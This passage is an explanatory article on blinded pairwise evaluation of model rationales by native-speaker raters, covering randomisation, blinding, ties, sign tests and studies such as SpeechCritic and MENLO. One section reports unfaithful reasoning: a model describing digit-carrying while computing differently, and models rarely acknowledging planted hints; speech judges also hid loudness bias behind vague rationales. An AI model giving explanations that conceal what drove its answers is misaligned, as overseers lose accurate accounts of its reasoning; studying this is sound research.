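# Blinded pairwise evaluation of model rationales by native-speaker raters

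## What a blinded comparison of rationales involves

In blinded pairwise evaluation, a person reads two outputs that language models wrote for the same task, without knowing which model wrote which, and says which is better or that neither is. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1927 paper by the psychometrician Louis Thurstone. The method rests on the assumption that people compare two things more reliably than they grade one.

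A rationale is the explanation a model writes for its answer. For example, a system that labels a post as abusive may add two sentences saying why. A model that solves a puzzle may write out its steps before answering, and this step-by-step rationale is called a reasoning trace. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates both kinds of rationale from highlights, which only mark the input words that mattered most. Because rationales are prose, they raise questions of tone and idiom that hardly arise for highlights, so researchers who compare rationales in Japanese or Korean look for raters who grew up with the language.

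### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of an explanation, such as a model's rationale. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to show that faithfulness can change while plausibility stays the same. An explanation that is both convincing and faithful keeps its wording, but the system behind it is replaced with one that reaches the same answer in a different way. Readers find the explanation just as convincing, but it is no longer faithful.

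*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the sum, the model described carrying digits as schoolchildren do. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had also used something like a lookup table, which the explanation left out. In other experiments the paper reviews, researchers planted an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues concede that some researchers think such tests overstate the problem, but they regard any notable rate of such omissions as dangerous.

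A rater who reads the account of carrying digits can see that the explanation is correct and clear, but not whether it describes how the model got its answer. A human comparison therefore measures plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about participant studies in general, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) holds that testing faithfulness requires systematically changing the input or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer. Raters can still check a rationale's facts, but only against the world, not against the model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) seems right to argue that a model that writes plausible rationales deserves credit for writing them, which is a real skill, but not yet for explaining its decisions.

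Preference is also a poor guide to a rationale's usefulness. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful but performed significantly better with the other.

### One trial, step by step

The following trial is invented, but the proverb is real. *Nasake wa hito no tame narazu* literally means "kindness is not for other people's sake". It traditionally means that kindness comes back to whoever shows it. A common modern misreading is that kindness does the recipient no good.

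A researcher draws the proverb at random from a list of 200, so that nobody can pick items that favor one model. Models A and B receive the same prompt, which states the traditional meaning and asks for an explanation in Japanese. Supplying the answer keeps raters from marking a rationale down because they dislike its conclusion. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues supplied it for this reason in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), after finding the bias hard to avoid in pilot studies. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), Elaraby, Litman and colleagues instead kept only the items on which all nine of their models had chosen the annotated answer, which left 30 items out of 400.

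Model A's rationale is three sentences long. It includes the meaning of *narazu* (an old form of "is not"), the unspoken ending "but for one's own", and a warning about the misreading. Model B's rationale is longer and in bullet points, with a story about a neighbour who helps carry shopping and later gets help in return. It ends by recommending the proverb as a way to thank one's boss, which would be awkward because it implies that the boss was kind out of self-interest.

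A script turns the bullets into plain paragraphs and picks at random which text goes on the left, in this case B. It writes "item 117: left = B, right = A" into a key file that the raters never see. Rater 4 reads the proverb, its meaning and the two texts, then gives an overall judgement by answering "right" to the question "Which explains the proverb better?" The rater then answers separate questions on sub-dimensions such as factual grounding (are the claims correct and checkable?) and cultural nuance (does the text fit how the community uses the language?), and may well choose "left" on one of them.

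The data file now holds "rater 4, item 117, overall: right". The researcher joins this file to the key file only after every rater has finished, and "right" then becomes a vote for A. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 decisive judgements (those that name a winner). The estimated preference margin δ is then 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

### Randomising order and assignment

The coin toss that decides which text appears on the left guards against order effects, the tendency to choose a text because of its position. Suppose a panel would choose A with probability 0.5 + δ if position had no influence, and that appearing on the left adds b to a text's chances. A then wins with probability 0.5 + δ + b from the left and 0.5 + δ − b from the right. If A appears equally often on each side, b cancels in the average. If A always appears on the left, its expected win rate exceeds 0.5 by δ + b, and the results can't be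 used to separate the two terms.

Independent coin tosses give an equal split only on average. With 20 items, a split of 13 to 7 or more uneven occurs about one time in four. Counterbalancing removes that risk by fixing the split at ten and ten in advance. The size of b in practice has to be measured.

The order of the items should also be shuffled, because raters tire and their standards drift. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a Latin square, a grid that puts each condition in each position equally often, so that fatigue would affect all ten models equally. Items should be assigned to raters at random too. Otherwise, one rater who loves long answers could receive all the proverbs, and the results for proverbs would reflect that rater's taste. Song and colleagues went further and had the same three raters judge every system's translation of a given document,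 so that no system could gain from a lenient panel.

### How blinding fails

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the reviewers' packets omitted model identities, automated judges' verdicts and confidence scores. The paper warns that a response can still reveal its model in its own text, with a phrase such as "As a model trained by…".

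Style is harder to remove. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a classifier that identified with high accuracy which model had written a text. Much of the signal was in word choice and some in formatting, and accuracy stayed well above chance even on summaries of the texts. A human rater who uses one chatbot every day may also recognize its style. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which used models as judges, describes stripping stylistic markers "where possible". Removing a rationale's style completely would change what is being tested, because style is part of what raters are there to judge.

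Length can reveal that a wordy model wrote a rationale, and it can also sway raters who haven't recognized the model. Elaraby and colleagues found that length was a significant predictor of how persuasive a rationale seemed, second only to whether it argued against the alternative.

Raters' prior knowledge can also undermine blinding. The participants in *Response drift across frontier large language models* had put 62 questions to ten models and collected the 620 answers that they later rated blind. Some of them probably remembered a few. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) counterbalanced the order and hid the labels, but its only rater was one of the paper's authors, who was presumably practised at spotting the style under study. Seeing automated judges' scores can also influence raters, so *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in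 Large Language Models* (2025) hid those along with the models' names. A simple way to check the blinding, familiar from drug trials, is to ask raters at the end to guess which system wrote what.

### Pairs, scores and ties

The main alternative to comparing pairs is to show raters one output at a time and ask for a score. One rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and comparing pairs avoids that difference. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested both methods with the same 15 experts on the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement on the ranking was higher with pairs (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than with scores (0.697), and the gap tended to be wider on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

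For text the gain looks smaller. Song and colleagues measured agreement among professional translators with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, α was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. Choosing the better of two translations raised it only slightly, to 0.238 and 0.240, but cost about a third less. Agreement was higher, at 0.251 and 0.359, when translators marked errors with both translations in view.

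Pairwise comparison does not show how good a rationale is in absolute terms, because one of two very bad rationales can still win. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of models. Nine models make 36 pairs per item, so the 30 items that Elaraby and colleagues kept yielded 1,080 comparisons, and they sent only a sample to human raters. Researchers also cannot assume that comparing responses and scoring them individually measure the same opinion. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), scores that raters gave to two responses side by side implied a different order from scores given one at a time in 58% of 500 comparisons.

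Researchers must also decide what raters can do when neither output seems better. They can forbid ties, offer a single "no difference" button, or separate "both good" from "both bad", which recovers a little of the information about absolute quality that pairwise comparison leaves out. Song and colleagues used a five-point scale running from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. The choice matters because raters differ in how readily they call a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an automated judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. They disagreed mostly about what counted as a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the margin also depends on how the analyst counts ties, for example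 by dropping them or splitting them between the models.

### Judgements, items and raters

The human check in *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) reports 120 ratings of 72 sentence pairs by five raters. The pairs were split into three batches of 24. Two people rated the first batch, two others rated the second, and one more rated the third. The ratings, pairs and raters are samples of different things. Another rating of an already rated pair helps show how far raters agree, but gives no information about pairs outside the sample. If one rater judged another hundred pairs, we would learn more about the texts and that rater, but nothing about other people.

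Ratings from the same person are not independent, so an analysis that treats 120 ratings as independent when raters each judged many comparisons will overstate its certainty. *Who Pays More for Safety?* had only one Korean-speaking rater, who judged roughly 100 comparisons, and that person's individual taste affected all of those judgments.

### Why native speakers, and what the term covers

Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation always explains something to someone, so a judgment of its quality holds only for the group that made it, such as native Spanish speakers reading Spanish. Reviewers can also catch problems that automatic checks miss. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, reviewers found that 9.5% of 972 sampled responses mixed languages, which an automatic rule rarely detected.

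Researchers often recruit raters by a criterion that only approximates the one they need. Native speakers acquired the language in childhood, whereas people who speak it well may have learned it at university, and residents of the country may be neither native nor proficient speakers. A woman who left Osaka for Berlin at twelve is a native speaker of Japanese but may not know current office etiquette, which a Brazilian who has worked in Hamamatsu for twenty years may know thoroughly. The woman is the safer choice for judging grammar, but the Brazilian is perhaps the safer choice for judging whether one could say something to one's boss. Wiegreffe and colleagues used location as a stand-in for competence in English, admitting only workers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and called this "likely sub-optimal".

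Native speakers also don't know everything about their language. Many would misunderstand the proverb in the invented trial, and if the screen didn't show the traditional meaning, they might well prefer a rationale that contained the same mistake.

### An early model: GPT-3 against the crowd

Wiegreffe and colleagues set much of this pattern for rationales. They asked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could explain answers as well as the paid online workers who had written three existing collections of explanations. Two of these, CoS-E and ECQA, cover multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The third, e-SNLI, covers judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

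For each collection, Wiegreffe and colleagues took 250 items and gathered three judgements per item, 750 in all, from 8 to 17 workers. A worker saw the question, the correct answer and two unlabelled explanations, and chose the one that better explained the answer. Workers could also choose "both equally good" or "both equally bad", and could mark a vote as close. The researchers do not report how they decided which explanation came first.

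The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with sample explanations from the crowdsourced collections in GPT-3's prompt, then with samples they wrote themselves. The margins in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, excluding ties.

| Collection | Samples in prompt | Crowd preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | δ for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | crowd | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | +0.19 |
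| ECQA | crowd | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | −0.11 |
| e-SNLI | crowd | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | −0.22 |
| CoS-E | researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | +0.42 |
| ECQA | researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | +0.01 |
| e-SNLI | researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | −0.05 |

The win over CoS-E means little, since many of its entries are barely sentences (one reads "being employed applying for job"). Matching ECQA is more impressive, but the researchers note that its explanations may have looked padded to the raters, because ECQA's writers had to say why the wrong options were wrong and the form hid those options. Agreement in the second run was modest, with α between 0.2 and 0.5. Even that range may overstate agreement, because the researchers replaced the work of any rater whose removal substantially raised α.

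A preference does not show what the raters liked, so a further study had workers judge explanations one at a time on seven qualities. They first saw the explanation alone and judged whether it was factual, grammatical and general enough to assess. Then they saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added new information, supported the answer, gave the right amount of detail and was acceptable overall. GPT-3's explanations scored very well on grammar but poorly on new information, averaging 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.6 for ECQA's. No single quality accounted for acceptability. Correlations with it ranged from 0.05 for new information to 0.31 for grammar.

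The two methods also gave different results for the same texts. GPT-3 tied with ECQA in pairwise comparisons but had a higher average acceptability score, 0.5 to ECQA's 0.1. It trailed e-SNLI slightly in pairwise comparisons but was far behind on acceptability, averaging 0.0 to e-SNLI's 0.7.

Wiegreffe and colleagues had given GPT-3 the correct answers, so they separately checked which questions it would get right without them. It got about half right. Raters found its explanations roughly as acceptable for the questions it missed as for those it got right, and the researchers concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

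Their items were all in English, and their raters were all English speakers. Later studies have compared paired outputs in other languages, 47 of them in *MENLO* (2025), and have extended the comparison from short explanations to long reasoning traces.

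## Ten Japanese-speaking raters compare a speech judge's explanations

A speech judge is a model that picks the better of two recordings, which spares researchers the cost of a human listening test. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained several speech judges to explain their choices and asked people to compare the explanations. These raters could check a claim only by listening to the recordings, which made their job harder than that of the people who read GPT-3's explanations.

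In a task that resembles dubbing, each judge receives an English recording, two Japanese recordings of the same line, and transcripts. It compares the Japanese recordings on five aspects: how well the voice, emotion and timing match the English, how authentic the pronunciation is, and whether there are technical faults such as clicks. For each aspect, it writes an observation about both recordings and gives a verdict, which may be a tie. It then names an overall winner and summarizes its reasons. The observations and summary make up the rationale. A useful rationale describes something a listener can find in the recordings, such as a pause before a particular word.

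Huo and colleagues built their judges from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that accepts audio. They fine-tuned it on roughly 8,000 examples of verdicts and rationales written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and called the result SFT, for supervised fine-tuning. They made SFT+RL by training this judge further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and ignored the text of the rationales. For the audio-adapted SFT judge, fine-tuning also changed the parts of the model that process sound. Two further judges learned by on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a model writes a response and then adjusts its word-by-word predictions towards those of a teacher model. The teacher was an SFT judge for one and Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger model with no training for this task, for the other.

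### What the raters did

Ten Japanese-speaking raters took part, but Huo and colleagues do not say whether these raters were native speakers. An earlier panel of 20 native Japanese listeners who understood English had chosen between the recordings, and their choices served as the correct verdicts. The judges' instructions and output headings were in English, so the rationales probably were too. If so, the raters needed their Japanese mainly to check claims about the recordings, such as that a vowel sounded foreign.

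For each comparison, a rater listened to the English recording and both Japanese ones, then read two anonymous rationales, X and Y, in random order. The interface hid the models' identities and all automatic scores. The 266 assignments consisted of 244 different comparisons and 22 repeats, and one was incomplete, which left 265 judgements. These numbers imply that, apart from the repeats, only one rater judged each comparison, so the study has no ordinary measure of agreement between raters.

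Raters were instructed to judge the explanation itself, and not to favour a rationale because its verdict matched their own choice of recording. They were also told to treat a rationale that described a difference they could not hear as worse than one that did not mention that difference. Without this second rule, a rationale could have been rated higher simply for listing more differences.

Raters then answered four sub-dimension questions, paraphrased here:

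1. Communication: which rationale explains the important differences more clearly and gives more useful pointers for improvement?
2. Grounding: which one backs its claims with more accurate and specific evidence that a listener can verify, such as a quoted word?
3. Consistency: whose observations better support its verdicts, both on the five aspects and overall?
4. Sorting, which Huo and colleagues call "dimension hygiene": which one more reliably files each observation under the right aspect?

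For every question but the last, raters could choose X, choose Y, call both good or not meaningfully different, or call both poor. The last question asked for an overall choice and offered only X, Y or "equally good", so a rater who thought both rationales were bad had no accurate answer. Raters also had to explain their overall choice in a sentence or two.

Two of the questions each combine two qualities, but a rationale can have one without the other. It can explain differences clearly without suggesting any improvement, or give evidence that is specific but inaccurate. If one rationale quotes five words and is wrong about two of them, while the other makes a single correct remark, raters could reasonably choose either one on the grounding question.

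### Why both rationales had to give the same verdict

Both judges had picked the same overall winner in every pair. If they had disagreed, a rater who thought recording A was clearly better might have preferred the rationale that favoured A, and the study would have measured the accuracy of verdicts instead of the quality of explanations.

Telling raters to ignore the verdict would probably not have stopped it from influencing them. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had language models score step-by-step answers on 12 attributes, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answers people preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors.

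Wiegreffe's and Elaraby's teams compared only explanations of the annotated answer. Huo and colleagues required only that the two judges agree with each other, so their raters also saw explanations of wrong verdicts. Both judges picked the wrong overall winner in 49 of the 244 comparisons. In another 122, the winner was right but at least one verdict on an aspect was wrong, and in the remaining 73, every verdict was right.

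Matching on the verdict excludes from the results every item on which the two judges disagreed, and their explanations may differ most on those items. The matching also applied only to the overall verdict, so a rater might still have preferred a rationale for getting the timing right.

### Results for four pairs of judges

The published results cover 108 of the 265 judgements. The other 157 concern other pairings, on which Huo and colleagues base no claims. Each cell below gives the number of judgements favouring the first judge, the number favouring the second, and the number of ties. For the sub-dimensions, "tie" combines "both good" with "both poor".

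| First judge vs second judge | Overall | Communication | Grounding | Consistency | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT vs SFT+RL | 3 / 11 / 14 | 2 / 3 / 23 | 1 / 11 / 16 | 1 / 6 / 21 | 2 / 5 / 21 |
| SFT vs Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 / 7 / 9 | 3 / 6 / 17 | 6 / 6 / 14 | 1 / 1 / 24 | 9 / 1 / 16 |
| SFT vs audio-adapted SFT | 10 / 6 / 13 | 1 / 3 / 25 | 6 / 3 / 20 | 2 / 1 / 26 | 5 / 4 / 20 |
| OPD (Qwen3 teacher) vs OPD (SFT teacher) | 15 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 / 16 | 13 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 4 / 16 | 6 / 5 / 14 |

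Across the four pairings, raters called a tie in 56% of grounding judgements and 81% of consistency judgements, but only 38% of overall judgements.

The raters favored SFT+RL over SFT on all five questions, most clearly on grounding. The reinforcement learning never rewarded the text of a rationale, so any improvement in that text was a side effect. Huo and colleagues suggest that it arose because the verdict and the rationale are parts of the same response, so training that changes one can change the other.

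### The sign test, worked by hand

SFT+RL's lead on grounding could be luck. The exact sign test calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided. It excludes the 16 ties, leaving 12 decisive judgements, 11 for SFT+RL and 1 for SFT.

Suppose that raters who noticed a difference were equally likely to favour either judge. Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. One outcome gives SFT+RL all 12 votes. Twelve outcomes give it 11, because the single vote for SFT can fall in any of 12 places. Another 13 outcomes favour SFT just as strongly. The p-value, the probability of a split this uneven or more so, is therefore:

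p = 2 × 13 / 4,096 ≈ 0.006

The overall judgement split 3 to 11, with 14 ties. Fourteen tosses have 16,384 outcomes, of which 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 = 470 give SFT three votes or fewer:

p = 2 × 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.057

Raters' preference for SFT+RL's grounding was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but their overall preference for its rationales narrowly missed it. This contrast is fragile, because the overall p-value would have been 0.013 if one of SFT's three overall votes had gone to SFT+RL.

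The test excludes ties because a tie carries no information about which judge is better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that the test remains valid for any number of ties. Given 12 decisive judgements, the probability of each possible split does not depend on how often raters called a tie. The proof assumes that judgements are independent, which is questionable in this study because ten raters supplied them all.

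The sign test also tests only the direction of a preference, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) points out in a comparison of coding agents. An 11-to-1 split gives p ≈ 0.006 whether there were 16 ties or 16,000, so readers also need the size of the preference. Among decisive judgements, SFT+RL's preference margin on grounding is 11/12 − 1/2 ≈ 0.42. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, SFT+RL gets 19 of 28 votes and the margin falls to 0.18. If ties count against SFT+RL, the margin is −0.11.

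*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* treats dropping ties as the best case. In the votes it analyses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21% when the margin was 0.1 or less. The grounding result has both a much higher tie rate, 57%, and a large margin. Perhaps SFT+RL's rationales were usually about as well grounded as SFT's, and better in nearly all cases where raters could tell them apart.

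Researchers disagree about whether to offer raters a tie. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a simulation of observers who declare no preference whenever a difference is small enough. Allowing ties narrowed the confidence intervals, but it also made the analysis underestimate real differences. Without that option, the raters in *SpeechCritic* might have shown a slight preference in those 16 cases, or they might have guessed.

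### Correcting for several questions

A p-value of 0.006 is weaker evidence when it is the smallest of many. The results table has 20 cells, and each could produce a false positive. If no judge were better than another and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may exceed 1 or be smaller than the one before it. Applied to the five questions about SFT and SFT+RL, the correction gives:

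| Question | SFT to SFT+RL | p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1 to 11 | 0.006 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Overall | 3 to 11 | 0.057 | 4 | 0.23 |
| Consistency | 1 to 6 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Sorting | 2 to 5 | 0.453 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Communication | 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 11-to-1 result for grounding remains significant after adjustment, but if one vote had gone the other way, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.19.

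No result remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across all 20 cells. The adjusted p-value for SFT+RL's grounding rises to about 0.13. The next smallest p-value belongs to the Qwen3-taught judge, which led on grounding by 13 to 2 (p ≈ 0.007, adjusted p ≈ 0.14).

The fair correction depends on what Huo and colleagues set out to test. They treat grounding as a central criterion. If they had planned to test only the four grounding results, both of these leads would remain significant after correction, with p-values of about 0.03. But they don't report such a plan, and the p-value they give is uncorrected. Without a plan, the grounding result is a good reason to run another study, but not yet a finding to rely on.

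### What the repeated comparisons show

When a comparison came up a second time, the overall judgement matched the earlier one in only 6 of 22 cases (27%). Random choices among the three options would match a third of the time, or in about 7 of 22 cases. Overall judgements of individual pairs were thus no more repeatable than guesses, though with so few repeats the true rate could plausibly lie between about 13% and 48%.

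Agreement on the four sub-dimensions ranged from 41% to 64%. This may not be the improvement it appears to be, because raters chose ties so often that even unrelated answers would often match. If ties were as common among the repeats as in the results table, and the remaining votes split evenly between X and Y, chance agreement would be about 41% for grounding, 49% for sorting, 59% for communication and 67% for consistency. The reported range is close to that. Chance agreement would be lower, and the result more encouraging, if Huo and colleagues counted "both good" and "both poor" as different answers, but they do not say whether they did.

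The reported results also don't show whether the same rater saw a comparison both times. If the same rater did, raters often contradicted themselves, but if different raters did, each may have been perfectly consistent, with one always preferring brevity and another detail.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a more informative check, in which annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the two responses reversed. The delay makes it harder to answer from memory, and the reversal helps identify annotators who keep choosing the text on the left. The study also included pairs of identical responses to test attention.

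Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) were consistent more often than the 27% found in *SpeechCritic*. Ten participants returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The two studies' rates are not strictly comparable, because all 75 comparisons had originally produced a preference, whereas the repeats in *SpeechCritic* could include ties. Still, the gap between strong and slight preferences suggests that raters are least consistent when the two texts are close in quality, as many of the rationales in *SpeechCritic* seem to have been.

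Low repeatability alone does not overturn the 11-to-1 split, because random answers pull a result towards an even split. If every comparison between SFT and SFT+RL on grounding had a 1 in 28 chance of a rater preferring SFT, an 11 in 28 chance of preferring SFT+RL, and a 16 in 28 chance of a tie, two judgements of the same pair would match (1² + 11² + 16²) / 28² ≈ 48% of the time. That is well within the reported range, even though raters who had a preference would nearly always favour SFT+RL. The repeats do show that one rater's judgement is weak evidence about any particular pair. Huo and colleagues therefore use the study to find large, coherent patterns and examples of failure, and decline to claim a complete ranking of explanation quality.

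### Persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts

The judge with the Qwen3 teacher wrote longer rationales than the judge with the SFT teacher, averaging about 488 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 322. Raters preferred the longer rationales by 15 to 5 overall and 13 to 2 on grounding, and their comments often cited the apparent evidence. But the advantage appeared mainly where at least one verdict on an aspect was wrong or both judges had picked the wrong winner. Huo and colleagues see this as consistent with a possible bias towards verbose or persuasive text, and they do not treat detail as a sign that a diagnosis is correct.

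That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. At least one verdict was wrong in 171 of the 244 comparisons, or 70%. Even if correctness did not influence raters, about 14 of the 20 decisive overall judgements would come from such comparisons. The Qwen3-taught judge was also less accurate on the five aspects, scoring 45 out of 100 against the other judge's 52, which would probably raise that number. Huo and colleagues do not publish the counts needed to settle the question.

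A wrong verdict can also come with a good explanation. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the majority of a panel, usually of three listeners, and those listeners split two to one on 116 of the 290 test comparisons. A rater may therefore have heard what the rationale described, even when the verdict was wrong. Raters also had instructions not to reward a rationale for agreeing with them.

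Huo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the rationales from the text alone, including counting the cues each one tied to a specific place in the recording. The count predicted the raters' grounding preferences no better than chance, which is slight evidence that the raters were not simply favoring the more detailed rationale. The researchers discarded the model's rankings because a grader without the audio cannot check what is audible.

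Experiments that vary the explanation directly give better evidence of persuasion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people explanations of different lengths and asked how likely the model's answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

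Explanations can sway people even on matters they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had people rate the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions from 1 to 5. A model-written argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by almost half a point. An argument for the right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in another, perhaps because arguing for something obvious implies that it is in doubt. Raters who know Japanese well may therefore still be swayed by a confident description of a sound.

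The evidence on reasoning traces is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to check, with model answers that were right half the time. They conclude that reasoning traces, and explanations that argue for the answer, make people accept more answers, correct or not, but their figures show a much larger effect on correct answers. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones, while those who also saw a reasoning trace accepted 76%. For wrong answers, the published accuracy figures imply that acceptance rose from about 53% to 55% with traces and to 58% with explanations that argued for the answer. It fell to about 47% with explanations that argued both for and against the answer.

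Even a rationale that raters can verify by ear may leave out what decided the verdict. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six existing speech judges in a companion study, *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. They made recordings six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare pairs favoured the louder version, choosing it 54% to 62% of the time when ties count as half. None of one judge's rationales for these comparisons contained the words "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, level or decibels. All of them used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech).

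## Defining factual grounding and cultural nuance: the MENLO study

Raters can judge a sub-dimension consistently only if they agree on what it covers. In *MENLO*, researchers at Meta wrote scoring guides for two qualities close to factual grounding and cultural nuance, and native speakers used them to grade chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Mexican and European Spanish count as separate varieties, as do Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters. The raters graded answers, not rationales, but the guides could be adapted to a rationale's claims and wording.

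The study builds on audience design, the linguist Allan Bell's 1984 theory that people adjust how they speak to suit their listeners or to sound like an absent group they identify with. On this view there is no single native-like style, so a test prompt has to make the audience clear.

### Four dimensions and their prompts

The researchers divided native-like quality into four dimensions and wrote separate prompts for each.

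| Dimension | What raters judge | Example prompt, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the answer coherent, clear and grammatical? | What one change would you make to your country's schools? |
| Tone | Is it helpful, insightful, engaging and fair? | I've felt stuck for weeks. |
| Localized tone | Does it use local expressions and show cultural sensitivity? | How would you politely ask for a second helping at a friend's family gathering in this country? |
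| Localized factuality | Is it correct, complete and grounded in the local context? | Your host family is preparing for a local holiday. What might you help with, and what does it symbolize? |

The prompts began as English templates with blanks for details such as the country or the holiday. Native speakers from each region translated them and filled in the blanks. This kept the questions similar across languages, but the researchers acknowledge that prompts written from scratch in each language would better reflect how its speakers organise a conversation.

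### The scoring guides

Each question type had its own version of a five-point guide. Localized tone, for example, had separate versions for cultural relevance, formality and politeness, humour, and linguistic nuance. The table summarizes the versions for localized factuality and for formality and politeness.

| Grade | Localized factuality | Localized tone: formality and politeness |
|---|---|---|
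| 1, major failure | Obvious errors or invented facts; irrelevant or offensive to locals; crucial information missing | No grasp of formal and informal language, or a tone that doesn't suit the context |
| 2, minor failure | Some factual mistakes; mostly general information; answers only part of the question | Limited grasp, with significant errors |
| 3, pass | No obvious errors, but some claims not entirely correct; may miss subtle nuances or lack depth | No significant errors, but not the most appropriate politeness markers |
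| 4, good | Accurate claims; sound grasp of local nuances; complete and not patronizing | Good use of formal or informal language, and a suitable format for, say, a letter |
| 5, excellent | Completely accurate; detailed enough to interest a local; helpful extra context | Tone "perfectly suited to the context", with excellent local formatting |

Localized factuality covers more than accuracy. An accurate answer can lose marks for omissions or for "overly explaining basic local knowledge to locals". The guide also includes no requirement for evidence, and its heading for a score of 4 is "Sounds accurate and relevant".

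One published example shows the risk. A Swedish prompt asked about the cultural or historical importance of the "night food" at a stall in Helsingborg. One answer linked it in general terms to the eating habits of dockers and sailors, and got a 5. The other got a 3, though it named a local restaurant, cited numbered sources, and stated that night food has no specific historical meaning in Helsingborg. The first answer responds more fully to the question, but it gives raters nothing they could use to check the history.

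Defined narrowly, factual grounding is how far an output's claims are correct and supported by evidence the rater can check, and cultural nuance is how well the output fits the usage, norms and connotations of a particular language community. Raters would therefore judge a claim about a custom under grounding, and whether the output itself follows that custom under nuance.

### An answer can have one without the other

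Suppose a retired teacher in Osaka asks a chatbot, in Japanese, why people put pine decorations by the door at New Year. Answer A correctly explains that the decorations welcome the deity of the new year, but it addresses the teacher as *anata* ("you") in every sentence. This is grammatical, but it reads like a translation from English, and many people would find it rude towards an older stranger.

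Answer B leaves the pronoun out, as Japanese speakers usually do, and reads naturally throughout. It wrongly claims that the decorations are meant to protect the house from fire.

A should win on factual grounding and B on cultural nuance, if raters can keep the two apart in practice. An overall judgement would show only which quality mattered more to the rater. A foreigner who reads Japanese well could catch B's factual mistake with an encyclopedia, but might see nothing wrong with A.

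### Raters and agreement

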